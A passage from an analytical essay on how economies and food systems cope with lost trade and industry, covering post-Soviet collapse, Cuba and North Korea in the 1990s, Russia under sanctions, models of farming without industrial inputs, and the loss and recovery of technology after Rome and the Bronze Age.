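Surveys of firms also fit the theory. In 1992, after Russia had freed most prices, 46 per cent of industrial firms still said that shortages of materials limited production, falling to 22 per cent by 1995. In Poland the share was never above 6 per cent after mid-1993. In Kyrgyzstan, industries that used a lot of imported materials reported no more shortages than the rest, which suggests that relations between domestic firms had broken down too. Marin and Schnitzer, in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, found the same pattern in 165 barter deals in Ukraine.

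Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, largely because of heart disease, alcohol and violence. Russian output did not regain its 1990 level until about 2007. Blanchard and Kremer had doubted that the old production networks could be restored, and most never were. Russia recovered by exporting oil, gas and metals and importing machinery, which left it vulnerable when those imports stopped.

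### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba and North Korea had both relied on cheap Soviet oil, and each lost more than half of its oil supply within a couple of years, according to Resilience's *Peak oil futures*. Farms in both countries used tractors, chemical fertiliser and powered irrigation pumps.

Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters between 1989 and 1993, and its output by about a third, in what the government called the Special Period. Power cuts lasted much of the day. The state bought more than a million Chinese bicycles, and farmers trained oxen to replace tractors that had no fuel or spare parts. The average diet fell from about 2,900 calories a day to about 1,900. Some 50,000 people developed nerve damage that blurred their sight or numbed their legs, mainly because they lacked vitamins. But infant mortality kept falling, and Cuba had no famine.

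North Korea suffered a famine in the 1990s. The political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland estimate that it killed 600,000 to one million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population, according to Carnegie Council's *Famine in North Korea* (2007). The country had plenty of coal, but shortages of coal and electricity made each other worse. Mines needed electricity to pump out water, power stations needed the coal, and the railways needed electricity to carry it. Fertiliser plants also ran on coal and electricity. About 75,000 tractors were short of diesel and parts. Much of the farmland lay on slopes that depended on electric and diesel pumps, because the country had neglected gravity-fed irrigation, which would have suited the terrain better. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then swamped fields and mines. *Fuel and Famine* (Hayes, Von Hippel and Williams, 2000) calls the energy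 shortage an immediate cause of the collapse of farming.

Geography explains part of the difference. Cubans can grow food all year and don't need heating, while North Korea has cold winters and little good farmland. But South Korea has much the same climate and terrain. Zhang et al. (2025) make this comparison and put undernourishment in the North at about 41 per cent of the population. The South is also far richer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of government, but it does show that climate isn't the full explanation.

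How the two governments handled the food they had seems to matter more. Cuba kept its rations going for everyone, legalised the dollar in 1993 so that relatives abroad could send money, welcomed tourists and let farmers sell part of their crop at market prices from 1994. In North Korea the public distribution system collapsed (Feffer, 2006, *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*). Officials restricted private trade in food, and the government bought less grain abroad once foreign aid began to arrive. Haggard and Noland conclude that politics was at the root of the famine. Friedrichs (2010), in *Global energy crunch*, calls the North Korean response "totalitarian retrenchment", and in a later version contrasts it with Cuba's "socioeconomic adaptation". These are good descriptions, but Cuba was also a one-party state, so "totalitarian" explains little about the outcome.

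Even after adapting, Cuba still depended on imported oil. Venezuela later replaced the Soviet Union as a supplier of cheap fuel, and in January 2026 the United States cut off the island's oil supplies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026). The already struggling grid collapsed nationwide in early July for the third time that year, leaving 9.6 million people without power, as South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026) reports. By mid-October, The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) counted eight national collapses and blamed ageing power stations as well as scarce fuel.

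In November more than 100,000 Cubans were waiting for surgery and 3.5 million faced water shortages, according to YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026). Peralta's *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* (2026) reports that the shortages and blackouts were continuing that month. It is too early to know how many people have died as a result. The power stations are a fairly clear example of the upkeep problem Greer described, because Cuba had spent decades patching old plants and so had less to fall back on when the second cut-off came.

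### Russia's cars and the idea of going backwards

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the sale of many advanced goods to it, and hundreds of companies left. Russia exports food and fuel, so its case comes closer than the others to showing the effect of losing imported technology alone. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by 1 to 2 per cent, then grew for several years on heavy military spending.

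Car production fell much more, by about two-thirds in 2022. The government relaxed its safety rules, and in June Russia's largest car maker, AvtoVAZ, began making a version of its Lada Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it could no longer get the parts. This technological regress was brief, as airbags returned within months and anti-lock brakes, from a Chinese supplier, within about a year. Chinese brands went from less than a tenth of new car sales before the war to about half in 2023. In Moscow, a factory that Renault had left started assembling Chinese cars under the old Soviet name Moskvich.

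The economist Branko Milanovic expected a more lasting decline in Russia. Countries from Meiji Japan to Brazil have used import substitution, which means replacing imports with home-made goods, to catch up with richer ones. In *The Novelty of Technologically Regressive Import Substitution*, Milanovic argues that Russia would instead have to return to older technology. For thirty years it had bought its advanced equipment abroad and let its Soviet-era industries decay, so it would now have to revive them with the technology left over from that era.

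He thought this would waste people's skills. In earlier cases, semi-literate peasants learned some arithmetic so they could look after machines. In Russia, software engineers would have to become metalworkers because the country would lack the advanced machines that required their skills. When sanctions ended, nobody would want to buy the new factories' products because Western ones would be better.

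Milanovic says that nothing similar has happened in modern history. That seems overstated, since Cuba deliberately replaced tractors with oxen. But no industrial country of Russia's size had attempted such a return to older technology.

### Keeping the airliners flying

Aircraft were Milanovic's main example. Within a few days in 2022, Russian airlines lost leasing contracts, technical support, foreign software and insurance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Russia kept several hundred leased Western jets and registered them at home. Airlines stripped some for parts. By mid-2023 they had also bought more than $1 billion worth of parts through intermediaries in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China, according to customs records that Reuters examined.

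Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026), citing an analysis by the newspaper Kommersant, reports that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service in the summer of 2026. That is 19 per cent, about twice the normal rate. The state-controlled Aeroflot group had about a tenth of its planes on the ground, which experts consider normal, while the other airlines had 29 per cent. Experts told Kommersant that this was "not a bad result" after nearly five years of sanctions, but warned that it could get worse as the planes age.

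Russian airlines with more of the recent Western models have had the most trouble getting engines and parts, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). Meduza's *Unable to service engines due to sanctions* (2024) reports that Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 Airbus neo jets by November 2024. Aeroflot's low-cost subsidiary Pobeda, however, was still flying its entire fleet of Boeing 737s in 2026.

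Sanctions are not the only cause. Pratt & Whitney's engines for the neo have needed early repairs everywhere, and about 28 per cent of the planes that use them were idle worldwide in March 2025, according to IATA's *Urgent Action Needed to Ease Engine MRO Bottlenecks*. In Russia the figure was 52 per cent a few months earlier, so sanctions may account for roughly half of the groundings there.

Russia has also had trouble maintaining its long-haul planes. Early in 2026, 17 of Aeroflot's 59 wide-body aircraft were under maintenance, and the airline was sending landing gear to Iran for repair, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions ground over a third of Russia's long-haul passenger planes*. Later that year, Russia asked Vietnam for a wet lease, which would include crews and maintenance as well as planes. The planes would be made by Airbus or Boeing, so the deal would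 expose Vietnamese airlines to sanctions, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much more dangerous flying has become. Between 2000 and the invasion, more than 80 per cent of Russia's fatal crashes involved planes registered and maintained in Russia, and passengers were 20 times as likely to die in such a plane as in a leased one, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Many of the Russian-registered planes were old Soviet designs flying to remote airfields, so the gap overstates the added risk when approved mechanics no longer maintain a Boeing. Still, incidents with foreign planes became more frequent in 2023.

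Russia has been slow to produce its own replacements. Milanovic noted that the government's plan would raise production from 18 aircraft in 2022 to almost 200 in 2030, which requires growth of 35 per cent a year. The main hope is the MC-21, a medium-range jet originally designed around an American engine and many other imported parts. Refitting it with Russian ones has reportedly made it almost six tonnes heavier and cut its range from about 5,100 kilometres to 3,800, an example of the backward import substitution Milanovic described. Roslyakov (2026) writes in *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* that the plane will be no "silver bullet", even when it is available in large numbers.

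### Chips through third countries

Russia had never made advanced chips. TSMC manufactured Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors in Taiwan until 2022, and the best Russian plant works at about 90 nanometres, the leading standard around 2004. So Russian buyers turned to Chinese makers and to traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere who resell Western chips. China's share of Russia's chip supply has grown to about 90 per cent, according to *The Kremlin's plans for import substitution are collapsing*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. Ukraine, at war with Russia, has reason to exaggerate Russian weaknesses, but independent researchers also find heavy dependence on China.

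A blockade that lets some goods through works somewhat like a very high tariff. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that Russia paid more for sanctioned goods, often drastically more, even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. A missile factory will pay several times the usual price for a chip, which a washing-machine factory may not be able to afford. According to Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*, even the arms industry now gets some inferior components and has trouble planning production, though it has held up better than Western governments expected.

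### Was Milanovic right?

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, expected Russia to replace few high-technology imports with domestic products (*Made in Russia?*, 2022). Her *Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products* (2024) found that companies had mostly replaced sanctioned goods with similar ones from other countries. Her latest review, *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution* (2026), finds that despite heavy investment, output has fallen and dependence on imports has risen in many industries.

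A product's complexity did not reliably predict whether Russia could replace it. In Simola's sample of 22 products, Russian firms had failed to replace imports of simple cables but succeeded with fairly complex transmitting equipment, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds*. One possible reason is that the army needs transmitters and the state will pay for them. In the first eleven months of 2025, manufacturing grew mainly in industries connected with the military, while output of excavators fell by 24 per cent and of washing machines by 22 per cent, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 3/2026* (2026). Very high interest rates also discouraged buyers that year, so missing parts only partly explain these falls.

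High oil prices further hurt Russian manufacturers in 2026. They strengthened the rouble, which made Chinese vehicles and machinery cheaper, and imports grew. Re: Russia calls this "reverse import substitution".

Aris (2026), by contrast, thinks Russia is steadily closing the gap, in *Sanctions and war are forcing Russia to innovate*. Before the war, it made no sense for a Russian firm to spend millions developing a machine that would still be worse than a German one, but sanctions cut off access to the German one. Output of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, is indeed growing quickly, although the best computer-controlled models still rely on imported components, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions*. Simola's figures cover more industries, and they make it hard to believe that Russia is catching up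 in general.

Milanovic seems to have been right that domestic replacements would be worse, but he overestimated how many Russia would need, because in most markets it replaced Western suppliers with Chinese ones. He also expected software engineers to become metalworkers, but this has not happened on any large scale, and many of them emigrated.

### Leaks, food, fuel and institutions

| Case | Trade lost | Output | Technology | Health |
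|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1807–09 | Over 80% of goods exports for 14 months | Down about 5% | No known loss | Little known effect |
| Former Soviet republics, 1990s | Much of the trade between republics | Down about 35% by 1994 | Complex goods fell somewhat more | Russian men's life expectancy down 6 years |
| Cuba, 1990s | About 75% of imports within four years | Down about a third | Oxen and bicycles replaced machines | Hunger and nerve damage, no famine |
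| North Korea, 1990s | Over half of its oil | Down steeply | Pumps, tractors and fertiliser plants stopped | 600,000 to 1 million deaths |
| Russia since 2022 | Direct access to many Western goods | Down 1–2% in 2022, then up | Brief regress in cars, fewer new jets flying | No clear effect apart from the war |

Russia suffered relatively little, largely because goods still got through the sanctions. It could pay for them because it still had oil to sell, whereas Cuba in 1993 had little to offer foreigners besides sugar and beach holidays. Producing its own food and fuel also helped Russia, as it had helped the Americans in 1808. North Korea had coal too, but that wasn't enough because it couldn't keep its mines from flooding.

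Institutions probably matter at least as much. The Soviet republics had factories and trained workers, and Russia had vast supplies of energy, yet they still lost about a third of their output when firms could no longer rely on each other. Five cases are too few to separate these causes properly, and the countries differ in many other ways.

The rest of the world also kept producing what all five countries lacked. China made Cuba's bicycles and Russia's brakes, and foreign donors sent North Korea food. If foreign factories had stopped too, smugglers would have had no goods to bring in, and Russian airlines would have run out of parts once they had stripped their spare planes. A worldwide breakdown would therefore be more severe in this respect than the isolation these countries experienced.

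They may also make people look less capable of rebuilding than they are. Investors in Russia know that a new aircraft factory could lose its customers as soon as sanctions end, and until then airlines can get by with smuggled parts. A country that knew Boeing and Airbus were gone for good would have a much stronger reason to persist with its own heavy, short-range jet and keep improving it.

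## How many people could be fed without trade or industry

North Korea's famine began after its farms ran short of fertiliser, diesel and electricity for their pumps, and it would have been worse without foreign grain. If every country ran short of these supplies at once, few would have grain to send. Few people survive two months without food, and the world's food reserves would last only about four to seven months. Whether an economic breakdown killed a large part of humanity would depend mostly on how much food farmers could grow without factories and who got it.

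### What farms get from factories and from abroad

By common estimates, nearly half the world's people depend on food grown with factory-made nitrogen fertiliser. Farms also rely on diesel for tractors and lorries, and on pesticides to protect crops. Most maize farmers in rich countries buy new hybrid seed every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less. Irrigated fields make up about a fifth of farmland but produce some 40 per cent of the world's food, and many depend on electric or diesel pumps. Meat, milk and vegetables need cold storage.

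About a quarter of the food the world produces crosses a border, and roughly two-thirds of countries import more food than they export. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) ranks Australia, the United States, France, Canada and Russia as the largest wheat exporters in 2022. Russia has usually been the largest exporter since then. India exports about 40 per cent of the rice traded internationally, and Brazil and the United States together export more than four-fifths of the soybeans.

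*International crop trade networks* (2019) found that the rice trade is especially prone to cascading export bans, in which one country's ban leads others to protect their own supplies. In early 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months despite a good harvest, largely because India, Vietnam and other countries had restricted exports.

### If the power failed everywhere

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide and most industry stopped. It considers four possible causes. The electromagnetic pulse from a single nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across most of a continent. A severe solar storm could wreck large power transformers, which take years to replace. Hackers could attack many power grids at once, although such attacks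 have so far been limited. A pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19 could keep so many people away from work that the grid broke down for lack of maintenance.

The researchers don't estimate how likely this is. Jehn and colleagues cite estimates that together imply an over 90 per cent chance of at least one major food shock this century, but most of that risk comes from bad harvests in several regions at once.

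Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into squares up to about 9 kilometres across. For wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat, they compared the yield in each square with its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They also allowed for temperature, moisture and soil. Their equation has the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

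where each x is an input or a local condition and each β measures its effect. Because the equation uses a logarithm, the effects multiply. Going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to none cuts wheat yields by 45 per cent, and doing the same with pesticides cuts them by 39 per cent. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third, of its yield. Most fields lose less because they use less to begin with.

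In the first year after the disaster, stocks give farmers in the model about an eighth of their usual nitrogen fertiliser, a similar share of pesticides and enough diesel for their machines, but they have no electric pumps. From the second year they have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides. They keep only enough cattle to pull ploughs, and the manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, whereas many European wheat fields now get well over 100.

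| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall once tractors stop running. Losses reach 75 per cent in parts of Central Europe, where farming is very intensive, and are smallest in Africa, where many farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery.

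### Why the losses could be larger

The model compares farms that have tractors with farms that have long managed without them. A farmer in Iowa who lost a tractor would lack the oxen, ploughs and skills of a farmer who never had one, so the first harvests would probably be worse than the model predicts. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people could make and distribute enough tools, and say losses would be higher otherwise.

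They also left out differences in seed for lack of data, which they think makes their estimates too low. That is less certain, because places that use a lot of fertiliser also tend to plant better seed, so the model's estimate of fertiliser's effect may include some of the seed's benefit. The model is certainly wrong about some effects, since it implies that rice yields would rise by over 10 per cent without pesticides.

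Sri Lanka provides a partial check on the model. In 2021 its government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, and although it reversed the policy within months, the next main rice harvest fell by more than a third. The model predicts about the same loss for rice when farms also lack fuel and electric pumps.

The assumption about diesel is also optimistic. World stocks would cover about 16 months of farming, but only if governments reserved about three-quarters of the diesel for farms in the first year. Most lorries that carry food also run on diesel and can't switch to petrol.

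### What would happen to imports

Jehn and colleagues used these yield losses to estimate how much food countries could still import. In their model, a country whose yields fall by 30 per cent exports 30 per cent less, and importers don't find new suppliers. After a worldwide loss of industry, most countries lose 20 to 30 per cent of their wheat imports, while some in Africa and Europe lose 40 to 60 per cent. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt lose the most in tonnes.

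A government with hungry citizens would probably cut exports by much more than that. Suppose a country exports half its harvest, and the harvest falls by 40 per cent. If the country feeds its own people as before, its exports fall from 50 to 10 per cent of the old harvest, a cut of four-fifths. A country that normally exports less than 40 per cent of its harvest would have nothing left to export. Jehn and colleagues also leave out the loss of fuel for ships, and they describe their results as a minimum.

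They compare this with a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that leaves industry elsewhere intact but puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The typical country's wheat yields fall by about the same amount in both scenarios, but the war causes the worst losses in cold exporting countries such as Canada and Russia. Some importers, including Norway and Mongolia, lose up to 100 per cent of their wheat imports, and Australia is the only major exporter left. If a war blocked sunlight and also destroyed industry, many countries would lose 70 to 100 per cent of their food imports.

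### Eating the animals' food

The quickest way to feed more people would be to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuel. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) report in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* that 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops go to animals and another 9 per cent to biofuels and other uses. People eat the remaining 55 per cent. If animals return an eighth of the calories they eat as meat, milk and eggs, people now get about 59.5 calories from every 100 grown. Eating all the crops directly would raise that by nearly 70 per cent.

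People also waste about a third of their food. If they halved that waste and ate all the crops, the world's food supply would change roughly like this:

| Fall in crop yields | Food compared with today, if habits don't change | Food compared with today, if people eat all crops and halve waste |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 117% |
| 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 75% | 25% | 53% |

These figures assume that all the world's food is pooled, and they ignore the grain that farmers must keep for seed. Even so, how people use the harvest seems to matter as much as its size.

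Denmark did something similar in 1917, when war cut off its imported animal feed. It slaughtered most of its pigs and gave the grain and potatoes to people, and the death rate fell. But Denmark had working railways and a government that could ration food. Without refrigeration, much of the meat from hundreds of millions of slaughtered animals would also spoil unless people dried it. Stopping biofuel production would be easier. The maize that American refineries turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people.

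### Farming with animals and beans

The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land. A typical draft animal before the industrial age worked about 7.4 hectares, according to Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*. There would be more than enough cattle for farm work, even though modern cattle are bred for milk and meat. Training them and making yokes and ploughs would be harder. Cuba did both in the 1990s, but it is a small country and took several years.

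Nitrogen could come from manure, human waste, and beans or peas planted among other crops. Many American farmers already alternate maize with soybeans, so they have the seed to plant more soybeans. The model cuts fertiliser by the same percentage on every field, but governments could instead move some from the richest fields to those where it would raise yields most. This should increase the total harvest, because the first few kilograms on a field usually raise yields more than the last few. However, moving fertiliser would use scarce transport, and no one has tested it on this scale.

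Some engines can run on gas from heated wood. By 1945 roughly a million vehicles did, mostly in Europe. This is good evidence that people can build the equipment quickly, at least while they still have working metal shops.

If soot blocked the sun, farmers could plant hardier crops or move crops to warmer places. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a severe nuclear winter, rationing, cutting waste and eating crops grown for feed and fuel would raise the food supply from 15 to 51 per cent of what people need. The rest would have to come from seaweed, greenhouses or factory-made food. In *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (2017), Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues argue that everyone could be fed for ten years even if factories stopped working, but this depends on foods that people have never produced in nearly the amounts needed.

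### New Zealand's diesel

New Zealand exports enough food for about 20 million people, four times its own population, but it has imported all its refined fuel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues calculated how much diesel the country would need to feed only its own people.

At 9.9 tonnes per hectare, 117,000 hectares of wheat would provide enough calories and protein for everyone in the country. Growing it would take 43 litres of diesel per hectare, or 5 million litres a year, and short lorry trips would bring the total to 5.4 million. Potatoes would take 12.3 million litres and milk 38.7 million. The country normally uses 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year, including 295 million for farm machinery and other off-road work in agriculture.

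In October 2026 the government extended a deal to keep 90 million litres of diesel in reserve until August 2027, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026). The reserve would last nine days at the normal national rate, or less than four months if only farms used it, at their usual rate. It holds enough for more than 16 years of the wheat plan, but diesel usually keeps for only six months to two years.

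For a longer crisis, Boyd and colleagues suggest making biodiesel from canola, an oilseed crop. About 4,600 hectares would be enough, and an existing factory can press more than twice the oil required. But the country would still need a refinery to turn the oil into fuel.

The assumed wheat yield is nearly three times the world average and depends partly on fertiliser and pesticides. If it halved, New Zealand would need twice the land and about 10 million litres of diesel, still only a ninth of the reserve. So a diesel shortage need not cause a famine there, provided that the government saves enough fuel for farms and that farmers have the seed to grow several times as much wheat as they do now. People abroad who normally eat New Zealand's exports would have to find other food.

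### From harvests to survivors

Cole and colleagues assumed lower yields than Moersdorf and colleagues did: 60 per cent below today's, or about the level before the Industrial Revolution. They still found that the world could produce 2,400 calories per person per day, which is 115 per cent of what people need, but the food would not be where people needed it.

| Continent | Yield loss after stocks run out (Moersdorf and colleagues) | Calories per person per day (Cole and colleagues) | Months of stored food (Cole and colleagues) |
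|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48% | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 44% | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| Europe | 44% | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| Asia | About 32% | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Africa | About 26% | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Oceania | 48% | 7,400 | 13.2 |

The proposed solution is to move 440 million people, mostly from Europe and Africa to North America, in ships fitted with sails. This plan is hard to take seriously, because only about 50 million Europeans emigrated overseas between 1850 and 1914, when steamships were running and people had food while they waited to leave. Shipping grain to these people would be easier, if the countries that had it agreed.

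Europe may not need so much help. Cole and colleagues assume that its yields would fall by 86 per cent, nearly twice the loss that Moersdorf and colleagues estimate. With the smaller loss, Europe would have roughly four times as much food as the table shows, which is more than enough for everyone there. The regional figures are very uncertain, since even two studies that share an author differ this much.

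Yield losses are a poor guide to deaths. Africa's farms would lose the least, but the continent has less than two months of stored food, and many of its people already spend much of their income on food. ALLFED, a group that several of these researchers belong to, expects that if a disaster cut food production by 5 per cent or more, hunger would kill far more people than the disaster itself. That seems too strong for a loss near 5 per cent, which the world could cover by feeding less grain to animals. But livestock farmers in rich countries might outbid poor families for the grain.

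The season would matter too. If the power failed just after the northern harvest, people would have full grain stores and a winter to prepare. If it failed in early spring, they would have much less food and would still have to plant their fields.

A 45 per cent fall in yields could therefore kill relatively few people if governments shared food and changed how it was used within weeks, or billions if they didn't. None of the studies estimates which is more likely, because they leave out most of the politics. But they indicate that losing industry alone would be very unlikely to starve everyone. If half of humanity died, about 4 billion people would remain, as many as in 1974.

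## Whether societies recover lost technology

If four billion people survived a catastrophe, they might be unable to make many of the things that the world's four billion people made in 1974. Societies have lost technology before, and the best-documented losses followed the end of the Western Roman Empire and, about 1,600 years earlier, the end of the Bronze Age around the eastern Mediterranean.

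### Roman pots and roofs

Hardly any Roman peasants left written accounts, so the evidence about their lives comes mostly from what they threw away. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005) points out that Roman pottery was well made, plentiful and cheap enough for the poor, a combination that western Europe may not have seen again until the fourteenth century. His *Monte Testaccio* (2005) describes a 50-metre-high hill in Rome made entirely of broken jars. About 53 million of them had carried olive oil to the city, mainly from southern Spain.

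Britain lost the most. Potters there gave up the wheel in the early fifth century, and nobody used it again for almost 300 years, as Ward-Perkins explains in *A Return to Prehistory?* (2005). Builders also stopped using mortared stone and brick. Fashion might explain the change in buildings, but it is a poor explanation for abandoning the wheel, which is just a faster way to make thin pots. Ward-Perkins suspects that too few customers remained to keep a specialist potter in business. Kings could still get superb work, such as the gold jewellery in the early seventh-century royal grave at Sutton Hoo. The same grave contains a plain wheel-made bottle, probably an imported luxury, that would have looked ordinary in a Roman peasant's house. Southern Britain did not regain even its economic level from just before the Roman conquest until about AD 700.

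Potters across the Channel had kept using the wheel, so the British could have relearned it at any time. They seem to have lacked buyers more than knowledge, whereas in Henrich's model a skill dies out because too few people learn it.

Other evidence points the same way. Tiled roofs gave way to thatch and wood. Devereaux cites figures from Ward-Perkins that put the average cow at 115.5 centimetres tall before the Romans, 120 under them and 112 in the early Middle Ages. The drop suggests that farmers had less to feed their animals. Lead in Greenland's ice, released by smelting silver, shows a boom under the early empire followed by a long slump. Lead is a poor guide to dates, though, because mining in Spain declined in the second century, long before the empire broke up. By one estimate that Devereaux reproduces, Italy and Gaul did not regain their second-century populations until about 1200.

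Historians who stress continuity, such as Peter Brown, point out that people in Gaul and Spain went on speaking Latin, bishops gained influence, and Germanic kings employed Roman officials. Devereaux accepts that language, religion and literature show few sharp breaks. Brown also argues that the western economy had never been as rich as its monuments suggest, so it had less to lose. Shipwreck evidence counts against this. The number of wrecks falls from the second century, but partly because merchants switched from jars to barrels, which rot and leave wrecks harder to find. When the archaeologist Andrew Wilson counted only ships carrying stone, he found that traffic held steady until about 400 and then dropped. Both sides can be largely right, since language and religion can survive while goods such as roof tiles disappear.

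Ward-Perkins blames specialisation for the depth of the fall. In a passage reproduced in *The Danger of Specialization* (2021), he argues that if the ancient economy had consisted of simple, self-sufficient districts, some of them would have survived. This is close to Manheim's argument about fragility. But the eastern empire was just as specialised, and its sea trade recovered in the sixth century and did not fall steeply until after 650, by which time the empire had lost Egypt and Syria. Specialisation made the loss worse, but it seems that the state had to fail before the loss could begin.

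### After the Bronze Age

Bronze is roughly nine parts copper to one part tin. Around 1300 BC much of the copper came from Cyprus, while tin was rare and some of it probably came from Central Asia. A ship that sank off Uluburun in southern Turkey at about that time carried ten tonnes of copper and one of tin. The kingdoms that bought these metals also exchanged grain, craftsmen and royal brides. Within a century of 1200 BC the Hittite Empire in Turkey and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece had vanished. The archaeologist Eric Cline argues in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that drought, earthquakes, invasions and revolts struck states that relied on one another, so each failure weakened the rest.

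In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), Cline asks why some societies recovered from the Late Bronze Age collapse. Assyria and Babylonia had dependable rivers and kept their governments, armies and scribes. Egypt survived but never regained its old power. The Phoenician ports did better than before because they took over the trade of their rival Ugarit, which attackers had destroyed. Cypriot smiths were among the first to work iron on a large scale. Cline attributes much of the recovery to adaptability, which is plausible but hard to test because he judges a society's adaptability partly by whether it recovered. Egypt and Assyria may also have been lucky in their rivers and enemies.

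Greece lost writing, but scribes in Egypt, Mesopotamia, Phoenicia and Cyprus never stopped using it. Only a few dozen clerks wrote Linear B at a palace such as Pylos, and nobody needed their accounts once the palaces had burned. Linear B had nearly 90 syllable signs. The alphabet that Greeks later borrowed had about two dozen letters, which made it far easier to learn, and ordinary people could use it for jokes and poems.

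Iron also turned out better than the bronze it replaced. Its ore is common almost everywhere, and a village with its own ore did not depend on shipments from Cyprus. Bronze from the period usually contains a normal amount of tin, so the tin shortage that historians once thought forced smiths to adopt iron may never have been severe. In these cases, people replaced a lost technology with a new one instead of recovering the old one. But the Greeks took centuries to do it, and they had literate neighbours to learn from.

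### What survivors would have to work with

After a worldwide regress, survivors would have no neighbours to copy and would have to learn from what earlier generations left behind. Optimists think this would be enough for recovery. Luisa Rodriguez makes the most detailed case in a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she published with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong. She considers an extreme collapse in which people lose farming as well as industry.

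The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books in such places could last for centuries. Soon after the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of the most important books around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they thought the libraries of small university towns would survive anyway.

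Books would save survivors a lot of time, because nobody would have to rediscover that germs cause disease, or that sugar, salt and clean water can save a child with cholera. Objects left behind could save time too. Engineers needed two or three centuries to make the first accurate metal screws, but a survivor could take one from an abandoned workshop and use it to cut more.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that farming and cities can't have depended on rare luck, because they arose independently in several parts of the world. His colleague William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and notes that survivors would start with crops and animals that were already domesticated. Industry began only once, in Britain, so this argument doesn't extend to it. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery in the eleventh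 century, but then stalled. Other societies might eventually have industrialised on their own, but British methods spread too fast for any of them to have the chance.

Some societies have failed to learn from examples in front of them. Rodriguez mentions islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans who lived beside the Pantheon for more than a thousand years and mostly couldn't make concrete. Neither group had a manual, but manuals have limits too, as Fogbank showed. Much recent know-how exists only on company servers and would become unreadable within decades if nobody could power and repair them. A technical library from 1950 would be safer and would cover steel, fertiliser and penicillin, but not advanced chips.

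### Making steel without coal

The strongest argument against recovery is that people have already dug up the fuel and ore that were easiest to reach. Lewis Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research and wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation. In his essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015), he concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult".

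Steel is a good test, because nearly every other industry needs it. Survivors would begin with scrap. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in buildings, vehicles and machines, and uses about 230 kilograms per person a year. If a tenth of today's population survived, the scrap would last them about 160 years at that rate. Four billion people would use it up in about 33 years, though they could melt much of it down again. Some of the steel would rust before anyone could use it, starting with thin sheets.

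To smelt new iron they could burn charcoal instead of coal, as European ironmakers did until the eighteenth century. Suppose a tonne of iron takes a tonne of charcoal, a tonne of charcoal takes 4.5 tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare of managed woodland in a cool climate grows 4 tonnes of wood a year. Each tonne of iron a year then needs

4.5 / 4 ≈ 1.1 hectares.

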